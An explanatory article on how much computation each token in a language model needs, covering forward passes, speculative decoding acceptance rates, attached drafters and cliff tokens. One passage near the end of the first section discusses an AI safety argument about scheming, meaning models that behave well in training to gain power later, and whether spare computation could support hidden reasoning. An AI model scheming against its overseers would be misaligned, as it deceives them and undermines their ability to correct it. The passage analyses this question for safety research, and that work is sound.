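# How much computation does each token need? Evidence from speculative decoding, early exiting and layer removal

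## What would it mean for a token to need less than a full forward pass?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each new token, the network runs once through all its layers and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. This run is called a forward pass, and the amount of computation it takes hardly depends on what the token is. A model does about as much arithmetic to add "America" after "the United States of" as it does to produce a digit that the rest of a long calculation depends on.

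Giving every token a full forward pass looks wasteful. Du, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Token Cost?*, point out that engineers had built several speed-up methods on this premise before anyone measured how much computation a given token requires. In their measurements, words containing digits were slightly easier for small models to reproduce than other words, contrary to what one might guess. Perhaps most digits in a worked solution only repeat earlier ones. Digits, operators, word length, frequency and position together explained only about 3% of the variation. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, note that nobody can directly observe a token's difficulty in ordinary text. Any claim that a token needs less than a full pass therefore depends on how need is measured, and the measures in use test different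 things.

### Inside a forward pass

Take Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta that researchers often study because its weights are public. It has 70 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and it has 80 layers. At every token position it keeps a vector of 8,192 numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as a representation of the token itself. Each layer adds to that vector twice. An attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward sublayer then works on each position separately. Write h(l) for the residual stream as it enters layer l, a(l) for what attention adds and m(l) for what the feed-forward sublayer adds. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give an update that amounts to this:

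h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

The plus signs mean that each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, so a layer can contribute a great deal or almost nothing. An engineer can also leave a layer out and still have a vector of the right shape for the next one.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The usual measure of their spread is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the vocabulary. If one token has all the probability, H is 0 bits. If one token has 97% and another has 3%, H is about 0.2 bits, and if ten tokens have 10% each, H is about 3.3 bits.

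Low entropy means that the output is nearly certain, but reaching it may still have taken a lot of computation. The middle digits of 4,817 × 9,263 have only one right value, so a model that can multiply would give them with almost no entropy, but only after doing the multiplication. The name of a new character in a story has high entropy, which no amount of extra computation would remove.

Because every layer writes into the same stream, one can also apply the output matrix early. The method, called the logit lens, is to stop at layer 40, for example, rescale the stream, multiply it by the output matrix, and read off a next-token prediction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this as setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. The lens works reasonably well on the early model GPT-2 and badly on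 some others. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers is often the input token. Belrose and colleagues get better readings with a tuned lens, which adds a small trained correction for each layer. A garbled reading at layer 40 is therefore weak evidence that the answer is missing there, since the stream may hold it in a form that the output matrix cannot decode.

### What a token leaves behind

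Besides a prediction, a forward pass produces a key and a value for the token in each layer. Attention computes these two vectors from the residual stream, and the model stores them. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token's query with the stored keys and uses the results to weight the stored values. Apart from the text itself, these keys and values carry all the information that passes from earlier tokens to later ones.

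Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, reports that Llama 3 70B stores 327,680 bytes per token. This is the product of 2 (a key and a value), 80 layers, 8 heads (parallel units of attention) per layer, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. Stopping early is complicated because all 80 layers contribute to the store. If a token leaves the network at layer 40, later tokens that run deeper will have no keys and values from it in layers 41 to 80. Moosa and colleagues, whose experimental model repeats one block a variable number of times, fill the gap with the deepest entry that exists, which works but changes the computation.

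### The price of a token

In a forward pass, nearly every weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, derives a rule of thumb from this: two operations per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token.

Attention to earlier text adds to the computation done with the weights. By Singh's formula, Llama 3 70B needs about 2.6 million attention operations per new token for each token already in the context. That adds 2% after 1,000 tokens. At around 53,000 tokens, attention takes as much computation as all the weights together, and at 128,000 it takes more than twice as much. The computation for a token therefore depends on its position but not its difficulty, so a comma at the end of a long report takes more than a hard sum at the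 beginning.

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the time per token, in the simplest case, as the time to read the weights from memory or the time to do the arithmetic, whichever is longer. When a chip serves a single request, reading takes far longer. Singh calculates that an Nvidia H100 then does 1/295 of the arithmetic per byte that would keep it fully busy. This spare capacity is why checking several tokens in one pass can take barely longer than producing one, but it doesn't show whether the 140 billion operations were necessary.

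Llama is a dense model, meaning that all its weights act on every token. Many recent models, including the one that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, are mixtures of experts. They replace the single feed-forward sublayer with a pool of separate ones, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts, of which each token uses 4. Mixtral 8x7B, an earlier model that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) discusses, has 47 billion weights, of which about 13 billion act on any one token. By the rule of thumb, it does about 26 billion operations per token, although memory must hold all 47 billion weights.

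Routing normally changes which weights a token uses but not how many, so easy and hard tokens take the same amount of computation. But the model in *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) has some experts that do no computation, and its router can send a token to more or fewer of them. A token uses about 8 working experts on average, with a standard deviation that grew to 3 during training. *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a way to convert an already trained model to work similarly, after which tokens with more uncertain predictions receive more computation. In models like these, routing has already removed part of whatever computation could be saved.

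### Three findings that are easy to run together

A token's slack is the gap between the computation it receives and the least computation that would give the same output. Researchers have looked for slack by using smaller models, using intermediate layers and removing layers. The results are separate findings, none of which implies the others.

Du and colleagues took correct answers written by a model with 72 billion parameters, showed smaller models the text before each token, and checked whether their top choice was that token. They define a token's sufficient compute as the least compute used by any model that matched it. On two sets of mathematics problems and one of programming tasks, a model with half a billion parameters matched 92 to 95% of the tokens. Its compute is therefore an upper bound on what those tokens require, given the text so far. The test doesn't show how early the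 large model settled on the same tokens. It may well have done so only in its last layers, since ordinary training scores the final output and doesn't reward having the answer early.

An intermediate layer of the large model itself may already give the token. Early exit stops at such a layer and takes the prediction from there, so it depends on there being tokens whose predictions stabilise early. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in calling these "easy tokens". When early exit succeeds, the remaining layers were redundant for that token in that context, but the next token may depend on them entirely.

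Removing layers is harsher, because a deleted layer is gone for every token. Csordás and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but hurt its performance in mathematics. They also cite evidence that models tolerate skipping most layers but not the first and last ones. Even if removing layers did no harm, it would not mean that the token was readable halfway up, because a model could lose ten layers from its middle and still need the final few to turn the stream into a usable prediction.

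"The same output" also means different things in different experiments. Du and colleagues check whether the top token is the same. Work on early exit often compares whole probability distributions, and work on layer removal often compares test scores. A small model might agree with a large one on the top token but give it a probability of 60% rather than 99%, and text sampled from the two would soon diverge. A model with half its layers removed might word every answer differently and still get the same test score. So percentages from these experiments can't be added up, or even ranked.

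The small models in the matching test always worked from correct text. Even then, a match rate of 92 to 95% means a miss about every 12 to 20 tokens. Some misses are harmless differences of wording, but evidently not all. When Du and colleagues let the half-billion-parameter model write a single token before the large one resumed, accuracy did not measurably change. With 64 tokens it fell by 9 percentage points, and when the small model wrote the whole answer it fell by 54. Most individual tokens therefore need less than the large model's full computation by this measure, even though the small model cannot write the whole answer without a large loss of accuracy.

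### Slack and usable capacity

If a token has slack in one of these senses, the network might be able to use the surplus computation for something else. Computation is usable capacity if it could do other work without worsening the output. Any usable capacity is also slack, because the network could do without whatever it can redirect, but slack isn't necessarily usable capacity.

One reason is that a forward pass both predicts the next token and computes the keys and values that later tokens read. Csordás and colleagues tested these two roles in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten school-level maths problems. They skipped one layer at a time for the earlier part of a text and measured what changed in the later part. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network, apart from a few at the very top, changed almost nothing there. But for predictions at the current token, those same layers mattered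 about as much as the early ones, so they look spare only when judged by their effect on later tokens. Ten problems are a small sample, though the difference was stark.

The weights are a second obstacle, because a layer that adds nothing useful to "America" uses the same weights that the next token may depend on. To do other work when the layer isn't needed, those weights would have to encode a second computation alongside the first. The results would have to pass through the same 8,192 numbers as everything else without disturbing the prediction, and Csordás and colleagues suspect that this width is already a bottleneck. Timing is also a problem, because the measurements above identify unneeded computation by comparing an answer that took less computation with the finished one. To use that computation for something else, a network would need some internal sign, before the pass was over,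 that the rest of the pass was unnecessary for the prediction.

None of this proves that usable capacity is scarce. Training might build a second computation into the weights if something rewarded it. We can find out whether it does by giving a model extra work and checking whether its performance suffers, but not by counting easy tokens.

The difference matters to a dispute in AI safety about scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later for the model's own goals. One argument against expecting scheming is that a schemer has to reason about its goals and situation as well as the task. That takes extra computation, so training should favour a model that uses all its computation on the task. The argument assumes that models have little computation to spare. Slack alone does not refute this assumption, because a schemer needs capacity it can use, either inside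 a single forward pass or in pieces that one pass can hand to the next. The fact that a model with half a billion parameters can also predict "America" does not show that the large model has such capacity.

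## How often can a small model predict what a large one will write?

Du and colleagues had small models guess tokens that a large model had already written. Speculative decoding uses such guesses while the large model is still writing. A small draft model writes the next few tokens, and the large target model checks them all in one forward pass. If the guesses are good, that pass yields several tokens instead of one. The speed-up depends on how often the guesses are good, so engineers have measured that rate for many models and kinds of text.

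Researchers at Google and DeepMind developed speculative decoding independently. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) was published first. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Both groups started from the idea that even difficult text contains many tokens that a much smaller model could guess.

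### Draft, check and correct

Here p is the target model's probability distribution over the next token, and q is the draft model's. One round with γ drafted tokens goes as follows.

1. The draft model writes γ tokens one after another, sampling each from q.
2. The target model runs once over the text and the whole draft. This gives p at γ + 1 positions: one for each drafted token, and one for the token that would follow the draft.
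3. Going from left to right, the algorithm keeps each drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and everything after it. It then draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled to sum to one. If it rejects nothing, it draws one extra token from p.

Each round adds at least one token and at most γ + 1, where γ is the number of tokens in the draft. The check takes little extra time, because the chip reads the large model's weights only once for the whole draft. The algorithm discards all the tokens after a rejected one, even if they look fine, because the draft model chose them to follow the rejected token.

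By the rule in step 3, a drafted token always stays if the target model gives it at least as high a probability as the draft model did. If the target gives it a lower probability, it stays only some of the time, such as half the time when q(x) is twice p(x).

### Why the output stays exactly the same

Suppose there are only three tokens, A, B and C, with target probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and draft probabilities q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The draft model proposes A 50% of the time and C 10% of the time, and the algorithm always accepts both. The draft model proposes B 40% of the time, and the algorithm accepts half of those proposals, so it keeps B in 20% of cases. In the remaining 20%, it rejects B and replaces it with a token that has a positive entry in p − q = (0.2, −0.2, 0). Only A does, so the replacement is always A. The algorithm therefore outputs A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%,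 which are the target's probabilities.

Leviathan and colleagues prove that, in general, the algorithm outputs x with probability p(x). The probability that the draft model proposes x and the algorithm keeps it is q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). If α is the sum of this over all tokens, a rejection has probability 1 − α. After a rejection, the algorithm draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled to sum to 1. The positive part is p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), which sums to 1 − α, so rescaling divides it by 1 − α. Multiplying by the probability of a rejection cancels that division, so x is output as a replacement with probability p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). Adding this to the probability that x is proposed and kept gives p(x).

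The same argument holds at each position in turn, so it covers whole texts. It also holds however poor the draft model is. Even random guesses would leave the output exact, though they would save hardly any time.

On real hardware, the match is exact only up to rounding. Chen and colleagues checked that the rounding made no practical difference. Chinchilla scored 45.1% on the HumanEval programming problems without speculative decoding and 47.0% with it. On a summarisation test, it scored 0.112 without speculative decoding and 0.114 with it.

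Some systems in use have less strict rules for accepting drafted tokens. Sharma (2026) notes in *When Is a Draft Accepted?* that popular software libraries offer such rules, including one that keeps any drafted token the target rates nearly as highly as its own first choice. These rules accept more tokens but give up the guarantee, so their acceptance figures overstate how well the two models agree.

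### What the acceptance rate measures

In the proof, α is the acceptance rate, the probability that the target model keeps a drafted token. In the example it is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. It measures the overlap of the two distributions and equals 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if no token has a positive probability in both.

With sampling, the acceptance rate can be high even when neither model is certain of the next word, because it depends on how closely the two models' probabilities match. If both models give "big" and "large" a probability of 50% each, the acceptance rate is 100%.

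Many systems instead use greedy decoding, where each model picks its most probable token. A drafted token is then accepted only if it is also the target's most probable token, which is the test Du and colleagues used. Acceptance rates under sampling and greedy decoding can differ a lot. With p = (0.51, 0.49) and q = (0.49, 0.51), the rate is 98% under sampling and zero under greedy decoding. In the example with A, B and C, greedy decoding would accept the drafted token every time, because A is the most probable token under both models.

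### From acceptance rate to tokens per pass

Suppose that each drafted token survives with the same probability α, independently of the others. The first k tokens then all survive with probability α^k. Counting the one token that the target always supplies itself, the expected number of tokens per pass is

1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

For α = 0.8 and γ = 5, the average is 3.69. Each token added to the draft raises it by less than the one before, and at α = 0.8 no draft length could bring it above 5.

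The gain in speed is smaller because drafting also takes time. Leviathan and colleagues divide the expected number of tokens by γc + 1, where c is the time for one run of the draft model as a fraction of one run of the target. If c is 0.05, the 3.69 tokens become a speed-up of about 2.95. The method saves time by reading the target's weights less often, but it increases the total arithmetic, here by a factor of 1.63 even without counting the draft model's share, because the target also processes tokens that the algorithm then rejects.

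Real text doesn't fit the independence assumption, because easy tokens tend to come in runs. If half of all drafts fall in passages where every guess is accepted, and the other half in passages where 60% are, the average acceptance rate is still 80%, but the expected number of tokens per pass rises from 3.69 to 4.19. Many papers report only the average number of tokens gained per pass, called the acceptance length, which gives only a rough estimate of the acceptance rate.

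### Measured rates, from T5 to DeepSeek-V4

Leviathan and colleagues measured acceptance for several pairs of ordinary models that nobody had trained to work together. The targets included T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, and LaMDA, with 137 billion.

| Target and task | Draft model | Acceptance rate, greedy | Acceptance rate, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL, translation | Table of word pairs | 0.20 | 0.19 |
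| T5-XXL, translation | T5-small, 77 million | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| T5-XXL, translation | T5-large, 800 million | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| T5-XXL, summarisation | T5-small, 77 million | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| T5-XXL, summarisation | T5-large, 800 million | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| LaMDA, dialogue | LaMDA, 100 million | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| LaMDA, dialogue | LaMDA, 8 billion | 0.75 | 0.74 |

A model with less than a thousandth of LaMDA's parameters could predict more than half of its tokens. Making the draft model 80 times larger raised that share by only 14 to 17 percentage points. In translation, a lookup table based only on the previous token predicted a fifth of the tokens correctly. The smallest T5 draft model gave the largest speed-up on greedy translation, 3.4 times compared with 1.7 for T5-large, which guessed more accurately but took too long to do so.

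These rates are well below the 92 to 95% that Du and colleagues found. Their models were newer, and mathematics and programming solutions can probably be worded in fewer ways than dialogue or summaries.

Later developers trained each drafter for one particular target. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave its model V3 a small extra module that predicts one token beyond the next. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 accepts 85 to 90% of these second tokens and writes 1.8 times as many tokens per second. With one drafted token per pass, those acceptance rates give 1.85 to 1.90 tokens per pass, which is consistent with the speedup. The company's follow-up paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), gives an acceptance rate of 80 to 90% in real-world use.

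Guessing further ahead is harder. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a later Chinese model, gives an acceptance length of 2.76 for that model and 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2, both with four speculative steps on a private set of prompts. It attributes part of the difference to DeepSeek having trained its module to predict only one step ahead, so the module does worse when it has to continue from its own guess. Under the independence formula, a length of 2.76 implies an acceptance rate of about 70% if it includes the token that the target supplies itself, and about 86% if it doesn't.

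The drafter DFlash writes its whole draft in one pass instead of token by token. It also reads the target's internal states, so unlike T5-small it is not an independent small model. The acceptance lengths in *DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026) include the target's own token. Among drafters trained on 100,000 samples, one with five layers had an acceptance length of 5.99 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 3.37 on MT-Bench, a set of chat prompts. Going from three layers to eight raised the acceptance length from 5.64 to 6.33 on MATH-500 but only from 3.18 to 3.50 on MT-Bench.

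Their full version, trained on about 800,000 samples, averaged 7.87 tokens per pass on MATH-500 with greedy decoding and 6.40 with sampling. The target was an 8-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3 family. When the target reasoned at length before answering, as most leading models now do, the averages fell to 5.82 and 5.06, so reasoning text is somewhat harder to predict than a plain solution.

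One of their results can be used to check the independence assumption. A drafter that made seven guesses at a time had an acceptance length of 5.21 on MATH-500, which by the formula corresponds to an acceptance rate of about 87% per guess. At that rate, all seven guesses should be accepted 38% of the time, and the observed share was 35.7%. The two figures are close, although the effects of runs of easy tokens and of falling accuracy towards the end of each draft may have cancelled out.

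DeepSeek has since replaced its one-token module. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the new drafter, which drafts up to five tokens per round for DeepSeek-V4, the company's current model family. Under live traffic, it sped up text generation for each user by 60 to 85% on the smaller V4 model and 57 to 78% on the larger one, at the same total system output.

For live traffic, they report speeds and the number of tokens checked, but no acceptance rate. We can't work out the rate from the speeds, because if each user gets text faster while total output stays the same, the system must be serving fewer users at once, and that alone shortens each pass. We can't work it out from the number of tokens checked either. At moderate load the system checked 4 to 6 positions per request, up from 2 with the old module, but it checks more whenever the chips have spare capacity. Their evidence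 on acceptance rates comes from tests on smaller models.

### Which tokens survive

In those tests, Cheng and colleagues trained three drafters on the same data and let each guess seven tokens at a time, so a pass could yield at most eight. Eagle-3, an earlier design, writes its draft one token at a time. DFlash writes all seven tokens at once. DSpark also does this, but then adjusts each guess to the one before it. The table gives acceptance lengths for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 target, with sampling.

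| Test | Eagle-3 | DFlash | DSpark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 5.14 | 5.40 | 6.11 |
| AIME25, competition mathematics | 3.92 | 4.15 | 4.89 |
| HumanEval, programming | 4.16 | 4.74 | 5.38 |
| MT-Bench, chat | 2.39 | 3.07 | 3.64 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult chat requests | 2.55 | 2.83 | 3.29 |

All three drafters did best on school mathematics and worst on chat. Competition mathematics was easier to predict than chat, even though people find it harder. A worked solution repeats its own expressions and follows standard steps, while a chat answer could continue in many ways. Difficulty does matter within mathematics, where DSpark gained 1.2 fewer tokens per pass on competition problems than on school problems. DSpark's results were nearly the same when the target model had 8 or 14 billion parameters instead of 4 billion.

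Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues saw the same tendency in 2023. Their 4-billion-parameter draft model sped up Chinchilla 2.46 times on programming and about 2 times on news summaries. They suggested this was because code is full of stock phrases, such as the opening line of a loop.

Labels like "code" and "chat" are coarse, however. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, grouped tests by the target's entropy instead. They trained six drafters on shared data for two Qwen3 targets and ran them on ten sets of tasks. Entropy was lowest on a set of short programming problems and highest on SWE-Bench, another coding test, which asks for repairs to real software. With the larger target, Eagle-3's average acceptance length fell from 5.35 on the low-entropy half of the tasks to 3.67 on the high-entropy half. For drafters that write all their guesses at once, it fell from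 5.72 to 3.27.

Within individual drafts, the accepted tokens tended to be at positions where the target model's entropy was low, and the rejection tended to come where it was higher.

Part of this is arithmetic. In these runs the drafter always proposed its top token while the target sampled, so the chance of acceptance was the probability the target gave to that token. If the target is evenly split between two words, no drafter can do better than 50%. When the drafter samples too, a perfect copy of the target would get 100% at any entropy. Yet DSpark's acceptance length in that setting was still 7.12 on the low-entropy tasks and 4.18 on the high-entropy ones, so small models also match the target less well where the target is uncertain.

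Fan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Flatter Tokens Are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training*, found that a draft model gains most overlap with its target model by training on tokens where the target's probability distribution is flat. The draft model learned little from tokens with one dominant candidate, and it learned that little quickly. Training on only the flatter half of the samples gave a final speed-up within 4% of that from the full set.

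Abdellatif (2026), however, found in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* that chat had the highest acceptance, at 56.5%, against 53.8% for code and 51.8% for algebra. The study paired TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and scored almost 100,000 drafted tokens from 200 prompts. Chat also had the highest entropy, although the correlation between entropy and acceptance was weakly negative, between −0.15 and −0.20. Abdellatif suggests that chat models share a stock of conversational phrases, which a small model learns easily.

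That may be true, but the scoring method could also explain the result. The study took the draft model's top two or three candidates at each position and averaged their chances of acceptance equally, although the draft model would propose the first far more often than the others. Suppose p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and q = (0.96, 0.03, 0.01). The true acceptance rate is 98%, but the equal-weight average is 78%, because the second candidate counts for a third of the score even though the draft model would propose it only 3% of the time. The error is large when one token dominates, as it often does in code and mathematics, and smaller when the probability is spread out, as in chat. The models are also old and the differences small, so the larger 2026 comparisons deserve more weight.

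How often a guess is accepted also depends on its position in the draft, but the direction of the effect differs between drafters. Cheng and colleagues measured the acceptance rate for guesses at each position when all earlier guesses had been accepted. For Eagle-3 on chat, the rate rose from 53% at the first position to 74% later in the draft, while for DFlash it fell from 72% to 63%.

DFlash's decline comes from guessing several tokens at once, without taking the earlier guesses into account. If a reply could begin with "of course" or "no problem", such a drafter may produce "of problem". Zhou and colleagues found another form of this weakness. When the token just accepted was not the target's first choice, the next guess of such drafters was about 40 percentage points less likely to be accepted, compared with 8 or 9 points for drafters that take the previous guess into account.

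Cheng and colleagues explain Eagle-3's rise by saying that the first words of a phrase make the rest easier to predict. Selection probably also contributes, because only drafts in easy passages reach the later positions. When Abdellatif scored every drafted token, even if an earlier one would have been rejected, acceptance rose by only 1 to 2 percentage points from the first position to the third.

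How often the target accepts a drafter's tokens depends on the drafter's training as well as on the text. Chen, Liang and Liu tested a DFlash drafter on government reports of about 32,000 tokens, far longer than anything in its training, and measured an acceptance length of 2.09. After further training on only 1,600 long samples, its acceptance length rose to 3.56 with the same target and the same kind of text. Differences in training also distort comparisons between papers. When Zhou and colleagues retrained four published drafters on the same data, the gap between the fastest and the slowest on school mathematics shrank from 4.60 times the target's normal speed, as published, to 1.53 times. An acceptance rate therefore measures how much a particular drafter can predict, and a better drafter of the same size might predict more.

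A drafter can also estimate which of its guesses the target will accept. DSpark includes a small component that gives each guess a confidence score before the target checks it. Cheng and colleagues report that a randomly chosen accepted token scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one 81 to 90% of the time. On chat, when the target checked every guess, only 45.7% of the checked positions yielded a token, counting the one that the target supplies itself. Checking only the guesses with high scores raised this to 95.7% but shortened the drafts. So the early signal a network would need to redirect unneeded computation can exist before the pass begins, at least in a separate drafter that reads the target's earlier internal states.

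## Does an accepted draft show that the large model's work was unnecessary?

An accepted draft does not show that the large model's work was unnecessary, because the large model still has to process the drafted token to check it. Acceptance shows that a model using much less computation can produce a token that passes this check. An acceptance rate of 80% therefore does not show that 80% of the large model's computation was wasted.

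### Where the speed comes from

Drafting increases the target's arithmetic. Leviathan and colleagues calculate that, even at an acceptance rate of 90%, the increase is 11% with two drafted tokens per round and 60% with ten. Even if the target accepted every guess, it would do the same amount of arithmetic as without drafting, because it still processes each token of the final text once.

The speedup comes from fetching the weights from memory less often. Sah (2026), in *Beneath the Tokens*, recorded this on an Nvidia A10G chip running a small Gemma 4 model, with a drafter that proposed two tokens at a time. One matrix multiplication took up most of the separately recorded computing time. With or without drafting, each run of it lasted 2.78 milliseconds and used about 96% of the chip's memory bandwidth but only 22 to 29% of its arithmetic capacity. Drafting reduced the number of runs from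 406 for a 590-token reasoning answer to 177 for a 588-token one. Across all prompts, the model wrote 1.91 to 2.19 times as many tokens per second with drafting.

Drafting helps least when arithmetic is the bottleneck, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it spared the target some arithmetic. A chip that serves many users at once already shares each fetch of the weights among them, so it has less idle capacity for checking drafts. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) measured the energy per token for eleven models in *Only Accepted Tokens Count*. For the dense model Qwen3-4B, the best drafter reduced energy per token by 56% when the chip served one request and by 19% when it served 64. With large batches, some drafters that propose long blocks increased the energy per token. Chen and colleagues, who developed DFlash, saw the same pattern in speed. On school mathematics, a version of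 Eagle-3 that had the target check 60 candidate tokens per round made a Llama model 1.9 times as fast with one request and 0.6 times as fast with 32.

Mixtures of experts can behave differently. Ma and colleagues measured a saving for one such model, Qwen3-Coder, that grew from 32% with 1 request to 51% with 64. Checking several tokens for a single user makes the chip fetch experts that one token would not need. With 64 users, it presumably has to fetch most experts anyway. So the saving still depends on which weights the chip has to read.

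Some designs do even more arithmetic to save time. In *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026), while the target model is still checking a draft, the draft model prepares continuations for several possible outcomes of the check. Most of these continuations are never used.

### Drafters that use the target's own work

A drafter like T5-small is independent and takes only the text as input. Most newer drafters are attached to their target model. Eagle-3, the multi-token prediction modules and DFlash all read the target's hidden states, which are the contents of its residual stream at earlier tokens. All six drafters that Zhou and colleagues compared are attached, as are those they list for recent models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Tencent, Xiaomi and Nvidia.

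DFlash takes the target's hidden states at five layers, spread from near the bottom of the network to near the top, and compresses them into one vector per token. Every layer of the drafter receives extra keys and values made from that vector. Chen and colleagues also trained a five-layer drafter without this input, and it sped up generation on mathematics problems by about 2 to 3 times. Five-layer drafters with the input reached speedups of 4.7 times on MATH-500 after training on 100,000 samples, and about 6.1 times after training on the full set. Using hidden states from five of the target's layers instead of three raised the acceptance length on MATH-500 from 5.38 to 5.64.

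An attached drafter predicts tokens from the large model's internal states, which is much easier than predicting them from scratch. Its high acceptance rate is therefore partly due to the large model's computation, and doesn't measure the share of tokens that a small model could have predicted alone.

This result could also be evidence of slack, though. If the target model's states at one token already help to predict the token three places later, the model has done part of the work for that later token in advance, and its full pass when it gets there may repeat some of it. This would be slack within the large model, and would not show that a small model could replace it.

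### How much of the future do the states hold?

Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Knows the Future*, looked for this advance work directly. They gave an ordinary model the question "what is two plus two?", followed by several placeholder tokens, and read its predictions at the placeholders. The correct later words of the answer were among the model's 200 most probable tokens, which is a weak signal but well above chance for a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens or more.

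The Apple team then trained Tulu3-8B, a model based on Llama 3, to make better use of it. They added up to eight mask tokens after the text, each standing for a token still to come. They froze the model's original weights and trained a small correction that acts only at the masks. For a layer with weight matrix W and input x, the output becomes

y = Wx + I · ABx

where A and B are narrow trained matrices, and I is 1 at a mask and 0 at an ordinary token. The model's normal next-token predictions therefore stay exactly as they were. A small extra network, the sampler, chooses the future tokens in order, taking each choice into account when making the next. On the following pass, the model checks these guesses against its normal predictions, as in speculative decoding.

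The table gives the average number of tokens per pass, counting the one that the model would have produced anyway.

| Test | 1 mask | 4 masks | 8 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, factual questions | 1.48 | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 1.54 | 2.18 | 2.38 |
| AlpacaEval, chat | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.52 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 1.84 | 3.75 | 5.22 |
| HumanEval, programming | 1.86 | 3.87 | 5.35 |

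Samragh and colleagues describe these figures as speedups of roughly 1.5 to 5.2 times, but the figures measure tokens per pass, not time. The last four masks still added more than one token per pass in mathematics and programming, but almost none on factual questions.

The model kept a reasonable part of the gain even when A and B had rank 1, the smallest possible size. A correction this small can't have taught the model much about language or arithmetic, which supports the paper's claim that the model already had most of the ability.

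It is less clear where the information about future tokens was. The masks pass through every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model and can attend to everything before them, so the model may compute this information at the masks, using its full depth, rather than already having it stored at the last real token. DFlash is better evidence for storage, since its drafter has only a few layers of its own.

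The method also doesn't save the large model any arithmetic. To have new guesses ready wherever a rejection occurs, the best version puts eight new masks after each of its eight guesses. Each pass therefore processes 73 positions: 64 masks, eight guesses and the last confirmed token. On school mathematics, a pass produces an average of 5.22 tokens, so the model processes about 14 positions at full depth per token, compared with one in ordinary decoding.

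### A few tokens can decide the answer

If a drafter matches its target on 95% of tokens, it will differ from the target about 50 times in a 1,000-token solution. In speculative decoding this does no harm, because the target corrects every difference. If the drafter generated the solution alone, each difference would stay in the text and affect what followed. Even if only one difference in 50 were harmful, there would be an average of one harmful difference per solution, and if harmful differences occurred independently, 63% of solutions would contain at least one.

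Real models show this kind of gap. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. On 7.6 million tokens written by the larger model, the smaller model's top choice differed at only 10.8% of positions, and at 6.8% in mathematics. Yet on AIME, a mathematics competition, the smaller model solved 12% of the problems by itself, while the larger model solved 57%.

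Many of the differences were trivial, such as "let us" for "let's". To find the ones that changed the meaning, Fu and colleagues had the large model finish the sentence from each of the two tokens and asked a third model whether the meaning differed. The meaning changed for 4.9% of all tokens, ranging from 2.8% in mathematics to 9.7% in question answering. A change in meaning does not necessarily lead to a wrong answer.

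In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated how each token changes a model's chance of getting the right answer. They took solutions by seven small models and, at each token, had the same model finish the solution 64 times. A "cliff token" is one at which the chance of a right answer drops by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling error. In one solution, Llama-3.1-8B was factoring 1,092 into primes and wrote a 7 where it needed a 3. Before that token it could still have succeeded, but most continuations after it were wrong.

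They then generated new continuations from the first cliff token in each failed solution. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of school mathematics problems, 60% of new attempts succeeded when they started just before that token, compared with 23% when they kept it. Even so, 32.4% of the solutions with a cliff token ended correctly, often because the model went back and corrected an earlier mistake.

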